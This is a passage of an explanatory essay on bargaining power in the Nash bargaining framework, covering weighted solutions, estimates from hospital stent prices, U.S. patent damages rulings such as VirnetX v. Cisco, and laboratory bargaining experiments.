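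Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this model with a version in which the parties hurry because the talks might break down. A shared risk of breakdown gives neither party an advantage, so the exponents stay equal.

The outcome of the patience model depends on the form that the cost of waiting takes. Suppose each round costs Ann 1 dollar and Bob 2 dollars, however much is at stake. Ann then gets all 100 dollars if she makes the first offer. With the costs reversed, she gets 1 dollar. If the costs are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties delay agreement. The outcome can also depend on the smallest unit of money. If two people are dividing one dollar in whole cents, and each loses less than 1 percent by waiting a round, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think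 this seldom matters, because people usually distinguish sums of money more finely than costs of delay.

### Power from the right to make offers

In these models, a party who makes all the offers has all the bargaining power. Anbarci and Sun describe several models that fall between that extreme and strict turn-taking. In them, chance decides who proposes in each round. As the risk of breakdown becomes small, each party's exponent approaches its chance of being the proposer. If Ann has a one-fifth chance of proposing in each round, her exponent approaches 0.2.

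They propose their own game in response to a common practice in research on job search. Economists in this field often give workers and firms unequal exponents and justify this by citing the patience model, but they also assume, for simplicity, that everyone discounts at the same rate. Under that assumption, the patience model gives equal exponents.

In Anbarci and Sun's game, there is no delay. Ann proposes a deal. Bob answers with a counterproposal and a probability p that the talks continue, and if they don't, both get nothing. If they do continue, Ann chooses between Bob's counterproposal and her own deal, shrunk to a fraction q of its value, where

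q = p^((1 − α)/α).

With equal power, q equals p, so a 10 percent risk of collapse cuts 10 percent from Ann's deal. If her power is 0.2, q is p to the fourth power, and the same risk cuts 34 percent. Bob can then press her hard at little risk to himself, and in equilibrium she proposes the weighted Nash point at the start. The game illustrates what a low exponent could mean in practice, but it does not explain why a negotiation would follow that formula, because Anbarci and Sun chose the link between p and q to produce the exponent.

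### Power from head counts

Kalai's second result gives the exponents a different meaning, as the relative sizes of groups with identical interests. Suppose Ann, whose utility is x, bargains with four people who all get the same utility, y, from any agreement. Nash's ordinary rule for five parties maximises x × y × y × y × y, which is largest at the same point as x^0.2 y^0.8. The four people therefore get the same result as one person with a power of 0.8. Kalai proved that the weighted Nash solutions are exactly the solutions that arise from copying the parties in this way.

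The earlier example in which Ann and Dan both care about one charity is a case of such copying. Treutlein uses a similar case to argue against the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. When two of three players share a goal, that goal gets 2/3 of the surplus under Nash's rule but only 1/2 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Treutlein thinks 1/2 is wrong because two players with separate goals would have received 1/3 each, or 2/3 together.

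García Segarra and Ginés Vilar, in *Weighted Proportional Losses Solution*, report that Kalai found the same obstacle for monotonic rules, which stay symmetric when the parties are copied. Anyone who wants a weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has to get the weights some other way.

The number of people on each side is a poor guide to their bargaining power. If an employer bargains with 99 workers whose pay always rises together, counting people gives the employer a power of 0.01, which is an implausible basis for predicting the wage. Counting people makes more sense for an arbitrator who thinks that an agreement affecting 99 workers should reflect all of their interests.

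### The weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky point

William Thomson introduced a weighted version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in 1994. The fractions that the parties get of their largest possible gains are no longer equal but stand in the ratio of the powers. If A and B are the largest possible gains, the agreement is the farthest feasible point from the fallback where

(x − a)/A : (y − b)/B = α : (1 − α).

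With a power of 0.2 for Ann and a fallback of (0, 0), Bob's utility must be four times hers. Solving 4x = 100 − x²/100 gives (23.6, 94.4), compared with (33.3, 88.9) under the weighted Nash rule. In money, Ann gets 5.57 dollars instead of 11.11. This rule never leaves anyone worse off than the lottery over dictators would, because the line from the fallback passes through the lottery's result, (20, 80). The weighted Nash rule also never leaves anyone worse off than the lottery.

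The rule can be wasteful even with two parties. Suppose Ann and Bob want things that don't conflict, so both can have 100 at once. With a power of 0.2, Ann is held to 25 while Bob has 100, although giving her the other 75 would take nothing from him. Dubra (2003), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, derives an efficient version from scale invariance, individual monotonicity and a restricted form of independence. This version lets Ann continue up to 100.

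García Segarra and Ginés Vilar object that the repaired rule isn't continuous. If Bob loses a hundredth of a unit for each unit Ann gains, there is no longer a free improvement, and her payoff drops from 100 to about 25. They propose a third rule, which starts from the result of the lottery over dictators and moves in a straight line towards the ideal point until it reaches the frontier. For two parties, this rule is efficient and continuous, and with equal power it gives the ordinary Kalai-Smorodinsky point.

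The table shows how many dollars Ann gets under each rule.

| Ann's power | Weighted Nash | Weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky | García Segarra and Ginés Vilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.11 | 5.57 | 15.24 |
| 0.4 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 30.09 |
| 0.5 | 33.33 | 38.20 | 38.20 |
| 2/3 | 50.00 | 60.96 | 53.59 |
| 0.8 | 66.67 | 77.93 | 68.63 |

Power affects the outcome most under the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives Ann less than the weighted Nash rule when her power is below 0.4 and more when it is above. The same power value therefore has different effects under different rules. The patience model supports the weighted Nash rule, but it gives no reason to use its exponent in the other two.

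### Power as the chance of winning a fight

People often use "power" in a more direct sense, to mean who would win. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies this idea to groups with different values. In its main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means losing habitats. The two groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values. They could instead compromise, for instance by removing mainly the animals that the ecologists care about least.

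Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. To illustrate, Tomasik uses the same frontier as Ann and Bob's, with the welfarists in Ann's position. If they have a 20 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists, so the fallback is (20, 80). The ordinary Nash product is then

(x − 20)(20 − x²/100).

Tomasik tries values of x in steps of 2 and finds the maximum near (34, 88). The exact point is (33.3, 88.9), which gives the welfarists 13.3 more and the ecologists 8.9 more than a fight would.

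This is also the weighted Nash point for a power of 0.2 and a fallback of (0, 0). On this frontier, putting the odds in the fallback gives the same result as putting them in the exponent only when the odds are 20 percent or one side is certain to win the fight.

| Welfarists' odds | Fight | Odds in the fallback | Odds in the exponent | Odds in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (10, 90) | (21.9, 95.2) | (22.9, 94.7) | (13.4, 98.2) |
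| 0.2 | (20, 80) | (33.3, 88.9) | (33.3, 88.9) | (26.2, 93.1) |
| 0.5 | (50, 50) | (60.8, 63.1) | (57.7, 66.7) | (60.8, 63.1) |
| 0.8 | (80, 20) | (84.8, 28.1) | (81.6, 33.3) | (87.6, 23.3) |

By Anbarci and Sun's condition, the exponent method never gives a party less than it would expect from a winner-takes-all fight at the same odds, so neither party has a reason to reject the deal and fight. The methods differ in how they divide what the parties gain by not fighting. When the odds are in the fallback, the parties bargain as equals over those gains, whereas putting the odds in the exponent makes the division depend on the whole frontier, including deals that one side would refuse.

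In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, and the paperclip faction is twice as likely to win control of all resources. If neither product helps the other side, the paperclip faction gets two thirds of the resources and the staple faction gets one third. But Tomasik observes that the staple faction can demand more than a third if it can fit paperclips inside its staples without any loss to itself, which it wouldn't bother to do if it won.

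Suppose that resources spent on staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips. With the odds in the fallback, half the resources go to staples. As a share of its best case, the staple faction's utility rises from the 1/3 it could expect from fighting to 1/2, and the paperclip faction's rises from 2/3 to 3/4. With the odds in the exponent, two thirds of the resources go to staples, and the paperclip faction gets 2/3, no more than it could expect from fighting. An arbitrator who used the exponent to reflect the paperclip faction's greater strength would therefore give all the gains from avoiding a fight to the weaker faction.

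Using the odds of winning to set both the fallback and the exponent normally counts the same advantage twice. In the earlier court case, Ann's 60 percent chance of winning led to a fallback of (45, 25) and a settlement of 60 to 40. Giving her an exponent of 0.6 as well would raise her share to 63 dollars. But the fallback and the exponent can be used together for separate advantages. If Ann is likely to win in court and is also more patient than Bob during the settlement talks, her odds belong in the fallback and her patience in the exponent.

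There is one further argument for counting the odds again. József Sákovics and a co-author model an agreement as the limit of many partial agreements, each of which depends on the parties' relative power. Suppose each partial agreement gives the parties what they would expect from fighting over the remaining gains, always at the same odds. With odds of 20 percent, they move from (0, 0) to (20, 80), then to (24.9, 92.8), and end near (25.3, 93.6), which is close to the result of using the odds twice. This is a reasonable prediction if the parties could fight again over every remaining gain, but in a single lawsuit or war they usually can't.

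The two sides may also disagree about their odds of winning a fight. Tomasik suggests this as one reason why people and animals fight when they could split the prize. On Ann and Bob's frontier, both sides can be somewhat overconfident and still find a deal. If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, (61.8, 61.8) is better for both than fighting. If each believes it has a 65 percent chance, no deal satisfies both. On a straight frontier, any overconfidence prevents agreement unless fighting itself does harm.

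Odds also change over time. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but likely to grow, so it should not settle early for too little. He compares its choice to that of founders deciding whether to sell their company. Waiting is also risky. Groupon refused Google's offer of 5.75 billion dollars in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

### Should power count?

Tomasik thinks power has to count because compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". This is convincing for the fallback, but the fallback only limits which agreements are possible. With a fallback of (20, 80), the welfarists can get anything from 20 to 44.7 without giving either side a reason to fight. The odds of winning don't determine where in that range the agreement falls.

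An exponent is useful for prediction if there is a known reason for it, such as a difference in patience. Otherwise, it is little more than a name for whatever the fallback and the frontier don't explain. Some exponent will reproduce any given efficient deal in which both sides gain, so finding one that fits a past agreement doesn't show what caused that agreement.

An exponent used to recommend an agreement has to be fair as well as accurate. Treutlein offers one argument for counting differences between the parties: someone who contributes very little to a compromise should not gain a lot from it, and treating all parties alike can ignore who contributed what. Matveenko quotes Ken Binmore's argument that people judge an outcome fair when each person's gain is proportional to that person's "social index". In Binmore's example, electricians and carpenters want to preserve the differences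 between their wages when all wages rise. The balance condition has the same form, with the powers in place of the index. But skill or contribution justifies a larger share in a way that being able to hold out longer does not.

Patience illustrates the problem. People who need money soon tend to discount the future more, so poorer parties often have less bargaining power for the same reason that they are more cautious. Suppose Ann's discount rate is 10 percent and Bob's is 5. Her power falls to 1/3 and her share to 20 dollars. Her caution had already cut her share from 50 dollars to 33.33, so an arbitrator who uses these exponents gives Bob another 13.33 because Ann needs the money.

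Nakada and Nakamura also object that, in practice, bargaining power is often hard to express as a single number. An arbitrator can avoid much of this difficulty by including in the fallback whatever each party could secure alone, which the other side can check. The exponents can then stay equal unless someone gives a reason for unequal ones that the fallback does not already cover.

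## Estimating bargaining power and defending the figure

Nobody can observe bargaining power directly, so economists infer it from prices that the parties have agreed. They estimate the frontier and the fallback, and then look for the exponent that makes the weighted Nash rule produce the observed price. If both parties value money at face value, solving Gerchak's formula for the exponent gives

Ann's power = (Ann's share − a)/(100 − a − b),

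which is her gain divided by the surplus over the fallback.

Sidak (2015), in *Bargaining Power and Patent Damages*, gives an example that fits this formula. Ann owns a patent. A licence would raise Bob's profits by 100 dollars, but he could also design a workaround that raises them by 40. If Ann earns nothing from the patent without a deal and they settle on a royalty of 30 dollars, she gets half of the 60-dollar surplus, so her bargaining power is 0.5. The royalty is also 30 dollars in all the other rows of this table, but the economist makes different assumptions about what happens without a deal.

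| Assumption | Surplus | Ann's inferred power |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's workaround is worth 40 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Bob has no workaround | 100 | 0.30 |
| Bob's workaround is worth 60 | 40 | 0.75 |
| It is worth 40, and licensing costs Ann 10 in lost sales | 50 | 0.40 |
| It is worth 40, but Bob can use it only by ending the talks | 100 | 0.30 |

The last row follows the outside-option principle, which makes such a workaround a floor under Bob's share rather than part of his fallback.

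The exponent is a residual, so it absorbs every mistake about the fallback or the frontier. A mistake about the fallback can't be detected from a single price unless the estimated power is impossible. For example, a workaround worth 80 would imply a power of 1.5, when power can't exceed 1. For the frontier, suppose Ann is as cautious as in the original example. She gets 33.33 of the 100 dollars with a power of 0.5, but an economist who assumes that she values money at face value will report a power of 0.33.

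The cleanest remedy is to watch the parties divide a fixed sum of money, since one split can be enough to determine the exponents. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, proved that a few simple problems are also enough to determine them when feasible sets need not be convex. But firms rarely negotiate over a sum of money alone, and they might bargain differently over it than over a contract. Researchers therefore usually have to work with many actual negotiated prices.

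### Hospitals and stents

Coronary stents are small metal tubes that hold open a diseased artery. In the United States, each manufacturer usually negotiates its prices directly with each hospital, and hospitals pay different amounts for the same product. For one drug-coated stent in September 2005, the middle half of hospitals paid prices within a 310-dollar range. Grennan (2011), in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, estimated that this difference amounts to 300,000 dollars a year for a hospital.

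A hospital might pay more because its doctors value the stent more or because it bargains badly. Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, separated the two with monthly prices and quantities from 96 hospitals between January 2004 and June 2007. Doctors choose the stent for each patient, and Grennan used their choices to estimate how much worse off a hospital would be if it lost one stent and had to use the others. This gives the stent's added value, which is the surplus that the hospital and the maker divide. The price is then

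price = cost + maker's share × added value,

and the maker's share plays the role of its bargaining power.

For one of the older, uncoated stents, the average price in September 2005 was 1,006 dollars, the estimated cost was 34 dollars and the average added value was 2,980 dollars. The maker therefore kept 972 dollars, or about 33 percent of the added value. Across the eight stents on sale that month, makers kept between 31 and 36 percent on average. Differences in bargaining accounted for 79 percent of the variation between hospitals for the same stent, and differences in added value for the rest.

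One price is not enough to estimate both the cost and the seller's share of the added value. Suppose a stent with an added value of 2,000 dollars sells for 700. That price fits a cost of 0 and a share of 35 percent, but also a cost of 100 and a share of 30 percent. If another hospital, where the added value is 3,000, pays 1,000 dollars, only the second pair fits both prices. This assumes that the two hospitals bargain equally well and that the stent costs the same to supply to each. Grennan relaxes the first assumption by giving each pair of hospital and stent its own average share and following the pairs over 42 months. The second assumption remains because the data were not sufficient to estimate a separate cost for each stent and hospital.

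Grennan tested how much the cost estimates matter. Makers keep 43 percent of the added value on average if supplying a stent costs nothing, and 25 percent if it costs as much as the lowest price in the data. The average level of bargaining power is therefore quite uncertain, but large differences between hospitals remain under all these assumptions.

The results also depend on what a hospital expects if talks with one maker fail. Grennan assumes that the hospital would buy the other makers' stents at the prices already agreed. If its contracts instead forced the other makers to supply the extra stents at cost, its fallback would be better, the surplus smaller and the makers' inferred power higher. If the other makers could raise their prices after the breakdown, the makers' inferred power would be lower. Grennan chose the middle assumption because neither extreme seemed to match how the industry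 works.

### Is the residual really power?

Grennan accepts that bargaining ability might be just "a measure of our ignorance" about prices, but gives reasons to think it is more. If it were random noise, it would not depend on which firms were bargaining. Yet the hospital and the stent explain 29 percent of the variation in bargaining ability, and the particular hospital-stent pair explains 65 percent. Hospitals also gained on the stent makers over time. The hospital at the 10th percentile of bargaining ability gained about 11 percent a year, compared with 4 percent at the 90th percentile, which suggests that poor bargainers were learning.

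These patterns make random error unlikely, but a lasting error about a hospital would produce them too. Grennan gives a plausible source of such an error. The model infers a hospital's preferences from its doctors' choices, but administrators negotiate the prices and may care more about money. If thrifty administrators valued the expensive stents less than the doctors did, their hospital would wrongly look like a skilled bargainer. Some hospitals may also belong to chains that negotiate for them.

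A hospital's size, region, ownership and teaching status explained almost none of the differences in bargaining ability. For uncoated stents, each extra percentage point of its business that a hospital gave to a maker went with a rise of about 5 percent in the hospital's bargaining ability relative to that maker. Hospitals may be trading volume for discounts, which requires administrators who can influence what doctors use. An economist could reasonably count that influence as part of the hospital's fallback rather than its bargaining ability, since it lets the hospital manage without any particular maker.

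Distinguishing bargaining skill from the value of walking away matters for predictions. Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town (2015), in *Mergers when prices are negotiated*, estimated a bargaining model of hospitals and insurers with claims and discharge records from Northern Virginia. They found that a proposed hospital acquisition, which the Federal Trade Commission had challenged, would have raised prices significantly, even if the merged hospitals had to bargain separately. A merger can raise prices without making anyone a better negotiator, because when an insurer drops one hospital, many of its patients go to another with the same owner. Someone who attributed the higher prices to bargaining skill might wrongly expect separate negotiators to prevent them.

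Gowrisankaran and colleagues also calculated that prices would fall by 16 percent if patients paid ten times as large a share of their bills. Patients would then have more reason to choose cheaper hospitals, so insurers could steer them more easily. This too would lower prices by changing what each side can do without the other.

### The equal split in court

In American patent cases, judges have had to decide what counts as evidence of bargaining power. A patent owner who wins is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty, which courts often estimate by imagining the licence the two sides would have signed just before the infringement began. A 1970 case, *Georgia-Pacific*, listed 15 factors to consider but gave no weights, and Sidak notes that when opposing experts apply them to the same facts, their estimates often differ tenfold or more.

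Nash's rule seemed to solve the problem, but trial courts split over whether to admit it. Some did, at least as a check on other evidence. In a 2011 case between Oracle and Google, the trial court excluded it. JD Supra's *Intellectual Property Bulletin* quotes Judge Alsup's remark that patent plaintiffs would naturally love a rule that gives them half the surplus, since real royalties are usually far lower.

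The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, settled the matter in *VirnetX, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2014). Despite the title, the dispute was with Apple. A jury had found that Apple's FaceTime video calls and a feature for secure connections infringed VirnetX's patents, and awarded $368 million.

VirnetX's expert, Weinstein, gave the jury three estimates, two of which used Nash's rule. For these two, Weinstein first estimated the extra profits Apple earned from FaceTime. One used the profits from adding a front-facing camera as a stand-in, and the other used surveys to argue that 18 percent of Apple's mobile device sales depended on FaceTime. Citing Nash, Weinstein started from an equal split of these profits, then moved it to 45 percent for VirnetX and 55 percent for Apple on the ground that Apple would have had more bargaining power in 2009. Comparative Patent Remedies'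 *Federal Circuit Trashes Nash* (2014) reports the resulting totals as $588 million and $606 million.

The Federal Circuit threw out the damages award. It reasoned that Nash's theorem produces an equal split only under certain premises, and that anyone who relies on the result has to show that the premises fit the case, which Weinstein had not done. The court compared the equal split to an older rule of thumb that gave patent owners 25 percent of the profits, which it had rejected in 2011 because the rule ignored the industry, the technology and the parties. It also found the move to 45 percent unexplained.

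This part of the ruling agrees with the theory. Weinstein's adjustment contradicted Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill. Without that assumption, only the weighted rule is left, and a bargaining power of 0.45 needs evidence just as any other value would.

The court's remaining objection is that jurors might hesitate to move far from the first number they hear, even if an expert could list every reason to depart from an equal split. That worry applies to any starting point, however well someone adjusts it afterwards.

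Lawyers and economists have read the ruling differently. Sidak calls it a categorical rejection of Nash's rule, but argues that it can't exclude all analysis of bargaining power, because without it a court would have no principled way to choose a royalty between the least the owner would accept and the most the user would pay. Sidak proposes that experts first establish that range, then divide it according to evidence about the parties' relative power.

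In the same opinion, the court was much more lenient about evidence from real deals. Weinstein's third estimate applied a royalty rate of 1 percent, based partly on six existing licences. Apple objected that VirnetX had signed three of them in 2012, when it was in a stronger financial position than in 2009. The court let the rate stand because the jury had heard about these differences. However, it rejected the sales figure to which Weinstein applied the rate.

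### What later courts have accepted

After the ruling, experts looked for models whose split depends on the facts of a case. Reed-Arthurs, Akemann and Teece (2021), in *Resolving Bargaining Range Indeterminacy in Patent Damages After VirnetX*, recommend Rubinstein's model of alternating offers as a starting point, alongside other evidence. The law firm Orrick (2023) lists the parties' discount rates and the time until the patent expires among the model's main inputs. In the licence example, if Ann discounts at 15 percent a year and Bob at 5 percent, her bargaining power is 0.25 and the royalty is 15 of the 60 dollars.

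That figure treats the workaround as part of Bob's fallback. If the workaround is only a floor, Ann gets 25 of the whole 100 dollars. An expert who uses this model therefore has to show that Bob could have used the workaround while the talks continued.

In *Wirtgen America, Inc. v. Caterpillar, Inc* (2024), a dispute over road-building machines, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware excluded such a calculation. Wirtgen's expert, Seth, estimated the most that Caterpillar would have paid for a licence and the least that Wirtgen would have accepted. Seth reduced the difference to the part that came from the patents, divided it using Rubinstein's model, and added Wirtgen's share to its minimum. The court excluded the analysis because of that minimum, which was Wirtgen's lost profit on entire machines, including features that the patents did not cover. It made up about 95 percent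 of the total.

Seth then removed the minimum and applied the model to all the profits Caterpillar had earned from the infringement. Four days after the first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware allowed this version and held that the jury should weigh Caterpillar's remaining criticisms.

The correction satisfied the law but is odd as bargaining theory. Suppose Wirtgen would lose 80 by licensing a competitor who would gain 100. With equal bargaining power, they would agree on a royalty of 90. An expert who ignores Wirtgen's loss gets 50, which Wirtgen would have refused. Estimating how much of Wirtgen's loss came from the patented features would have met the judge's objection without assuming that Wirtgen had nothing to lose.

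The Federal Circuit has continued to reject unexplained figures. In *Exmark v. Briggs & Stratton*, a 2018 case about lawn mowers, an expert discussed all the standard factors and then proposed a 5 percent royalty. The jury awarded $24 million, and the trial judge doubled it. Fish & Richardson's *CAFC Grants New Trial* reports that the Federal Circuit wanted the expert to tie each factor to the proposed rate.

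In May 2025, the full court made it harder to rely on past deals. *En Banc Court Scraps $20M Judgment Based on Inadmissible Expert Testimony* (MacDonald, Sahlsten and Ott, 2025) reports that EcoFactor's expert had derived a royalty rate from three settlements in which the other companies paid lump sums. The court found too little support for that rate and ordered a new trial on damages in EcoFactor's case against Google. Cleary Gottlieb's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) explains that the trial judge should have excluded the testimony because the evidence contradicted a critical fact the expert relied on. An expert who infers a bargaining power of 0.7 from earlier licences therefore risks exclusion if those licences do not contain the prices the expert says they do.

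### Before quoting a number

A person who says that a party's bargaining power is 0.5 or 0.7 should be able to answer these questions.

1. What were the parties dividing? Only the value that this particular deal creates belongs in the surplus.
2. What would each side have had without a deal? The evidence should not come from the price that the exponent is meant to explain. It should also show whether a party could have used its alternative during the talks or only by leaving.
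3. Why this number? An equal split needs a reason as much as an unequal one. If the reason is patience, a power of 0.7 means that the other side's discount rate is 2.3 times as high, for example 14 percent against 6 percent, and someone can check that.
4. If the number comes from earlier deals, were those parties in a similar position, and did they really agree to the terms claimed?
5. Has the fallback already counted the same advantage?
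6. How much does the number change if the estimates are wrong? In the licence example, a royalty of 42 implies a power of 0.7 if Bob's workaround is worth 40. If it is worth 30, the power is 0.6, and if it is worth 50, the power is 0.84.
7. Is the number a prediction or a recommendation? A patent court asks what the parties would have agreed by themselves, so fairness alone can't justify 0.5 there.

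## What people agree on in experiments

Economists who infer bargaining power from prices have to estimate the frontier and the fallback. Experimenters can set both in a laboratory, so they can test the rules and their axioms more directly. Utility is still hard to observe, so many experimenters pay people small sums and assume they value money at face value, as Bob does.

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, ran an early bargaining experiment with 60 male students. Ten pairs could split a dollar however they liked. Another ten did the same, but one person could get at most 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one person and 1 cent to the other. The pairs bargained face to face, and a pair that failed to agree got none of the money they were bargaining over.

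All 30 pairs agreed, and every pair in the same group made the same deal. The first ten pairs split the dollar equally, as symmetry and efficiency require. The ten pairs with the cap also split it equally, which supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would have given the capped person 37.5 cents.

The last ten pairs gave 20 chips to the person whose chips were worth 2 cents and 40 to the person whose chips were worth 1 cent, so each earned 40 cents. Scale invariance requires 30 chips each, because the value of a chip only changes the units in which a person's payoff is counted. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both assume scale invariance, and all ten pairs violated it.

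### Changing the units

Experiments in which people divide money may not count against scale invariance, because money is not utility. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe their 1979 experiment, which avoids this problem by having players divide lottery tickets instead. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. Because there were only two possible results, a player's utility is their share of the tickets, and the size of the prize affects only the units.

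Each player played four games against different opponents, communicating anonymously through computer terminals. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight other pairs each player knew only their own. The table shows player 1's share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

| Prizes (players 1 and 2) | Cap on player 2 | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Result, both prizes known | Result, only own prize known |
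|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally, as scale invariance requires. Players who knew both prizes gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings much closer to equal.

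A second experiment, with 46 pairs, suggests that the first group was not following scale invariance either. Players divided chips, and in one game player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75. Each extra chip for player 2 meant two fewer for player 1. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule prescribe 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. Players who did not know the value of each other's chips mostly settled on 50 each. They equalised the chips, which both could count, while those who knew the money values moved towards equal money.

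Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found the same pull toward equal earnings in a larger study with 51 pairs in Paris and 54 in Tokyo. In each of up to 12 rounds, players had five minutes to agree with a new partner on how to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. Both players could see what each would earn from any division. When one player's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the most common deal was 50 hens for the first player and 100 for the second, so that each got 100 eggs. Across all rounds, each extra egg per hen reduced a player's share by about 16 hens. The result was similar when 84 more volunteers divided tokens instead of hens.

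*Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2021) tested Nash's rule against equal gains, which does not satisfy scale invariance. Buyers and sellers chose how much the seller would produce and how much the buyer would pay. When the buyers had enough money, the agreements implied a bargaining power of one half, at which both rules make the same prediction. A buyer who is short of money has to settle for less output, so one more unit would be worth more to the buyer than it would cost the seller. Nash's rule then gives the buyer more than half of the total gain, while equal gains still divides it in half. The agreements strongly favoured equal gains.

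### Removing options and adding them

In both games with a cap on the tickets, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives player 1 a lead of 25 points. With equal prizes, the lead was about 2 points at most. When the prizes were unequal and both players knew them, player 1's lead was smaller with the cap than without it, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule predicts a larger one. In another lottery game that Roth and Malouf report, 19 pairs could share up to 90 percent of the tickets, with player 2 capped at 40. Nash's rule gives (50, 40), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives about (62, 28). Ten of the 15 pairs that agreed chose (50, 40), and no agreement gave player 1 more than 59.

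Navarro and Veszteg used taxes in place of caps. In one round the two players were identical, except that one paid a 66 percent tax on earnings above 75. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would cut the taxed player's share from 75 hens to about 66. Almost all pairs still split the hens equally. Taxes had little effect elsewhere too, unless they ruled out the kind of deal that people had been making. When they did, the taxed player earned about 11 units less.

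They conclude from this last result that individual monotonicity held as well. But the test was easy to pass, because they had set the taxes so that the Nash point always stayed available. Nash's rule therefore predicts no change and also satisfies monotonicity in these rounds, so the result gives no reason to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

The cap tests were also easy tests of independence, because the equal split was always available and no other deal paid more in total. *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) included games in which an unequal deal did pay more in total. Its 112 participants had two minutes to choose from a list of two or three deals in each of 22 games. In the games below, each pair could choose an equal deal, (40, 120) or (120, 40). If money is utility and nobody uses a lottery, Nash's rule selects the equal deal in the top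 two rows and an unequal one in the rest, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the equal deal in the top four.

| Equal deal | Chose the equal deal | Chose an unequal deal | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 94.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| (70, 70) | 83.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| (60, 60) | 78.6% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| (50, 50) | 46.4% | 42.9% | 10.7% |
| (40, 40) | 3.6% | 85.5% | 10.9% |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule accounts for more of these agreements than Nash's, but neither rule predicts the gradual decline. Galeotti and colleagues show that either rule could produce the decline if people differ in how much they care about equality and about the total.

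Lotteries complicate the comparison, because a coin toss between the two unequal deals gives each person 80 on average, and both rules prefer that to any of the lower equal deals. Many pairs used rock-paper-scissors to choose between the unequal deals, and the loser almost always honoured the result. Still, more than three quarters of the pairs took 60 each when they could have tossed for 120 and 40. Caution alone would have to be strong to explain that, since even someone as cautious as Ann would consider the toss as good as getting about 75 points for certain.

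To test independence, the researchers also offered (50, 50) with only one unequal deal, (40, 120). Removing (120, 40) should not have made the equal deal less popular, but its share fell from 46 percent to 32. The drop was smaller in most other games, but the average was still large enough to count as a violation. People seem to like an equal deal partly because it lies between two extremes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, unlike Nash's, allows for this effect.

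So independence held when the options that disappeared were far from an obvious equal split, and it weakened when splitting equally meant giving something up. Results from other laboratories are also mixed. Duffy and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Douglas Heckathorn in which people were more likely to reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky point than the Nash point.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

Most bargaining theorists assume that nobody accepts less than their fallback, which is what they earn if there is no agreement. In Navarro and Veszteg's data, 15 percent of agreements violated this assumption. In one round, one player had a fallback of 180 and the other had a fallback of 30. About 19 percent of the pairs that agreed chose an equal division of 100 each, and more than half of the agreements in that round left someone below their fallback.

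People would agree to equality only up to a limit. About a third of agreements were equal when equality required the stronger player to give up 17 percent of the fallback, and none were when it required giving up 62 percent.

The fallback mattered less than Nash's rule predicts, even when everyone got more than they would have by refusing. Under that rule, an extra hen in a player's fallback should raise their agreed share by 0.5 hens. The actual increase was about 0.1 hens in most rounds and roughly 0.3 in the most unequal ones. In earlier experiments by Anbarci and Nick Feltovich, the effect was about 0.35.

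The table shows how well each rule fitted the agreements. The "deal-me-out" rule applies the outside-option principle to an equal split of the money. It divides the money equally unless that would give someone less than their fallback, in which case that person gets the value of their fallback and the other gets the rest.

| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements it matched exactly |
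|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Equal gains | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Equal money | 20.6 | 45.5% |

Equal division of the money exactly matches the most agreements, but its predictions are far off when the fallbacks are very unequal. Deal-me-out predicted well here even though the fallbacks were payments for failing to agree, which in theory should shift the split.

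### How often negotiators miss the frontier

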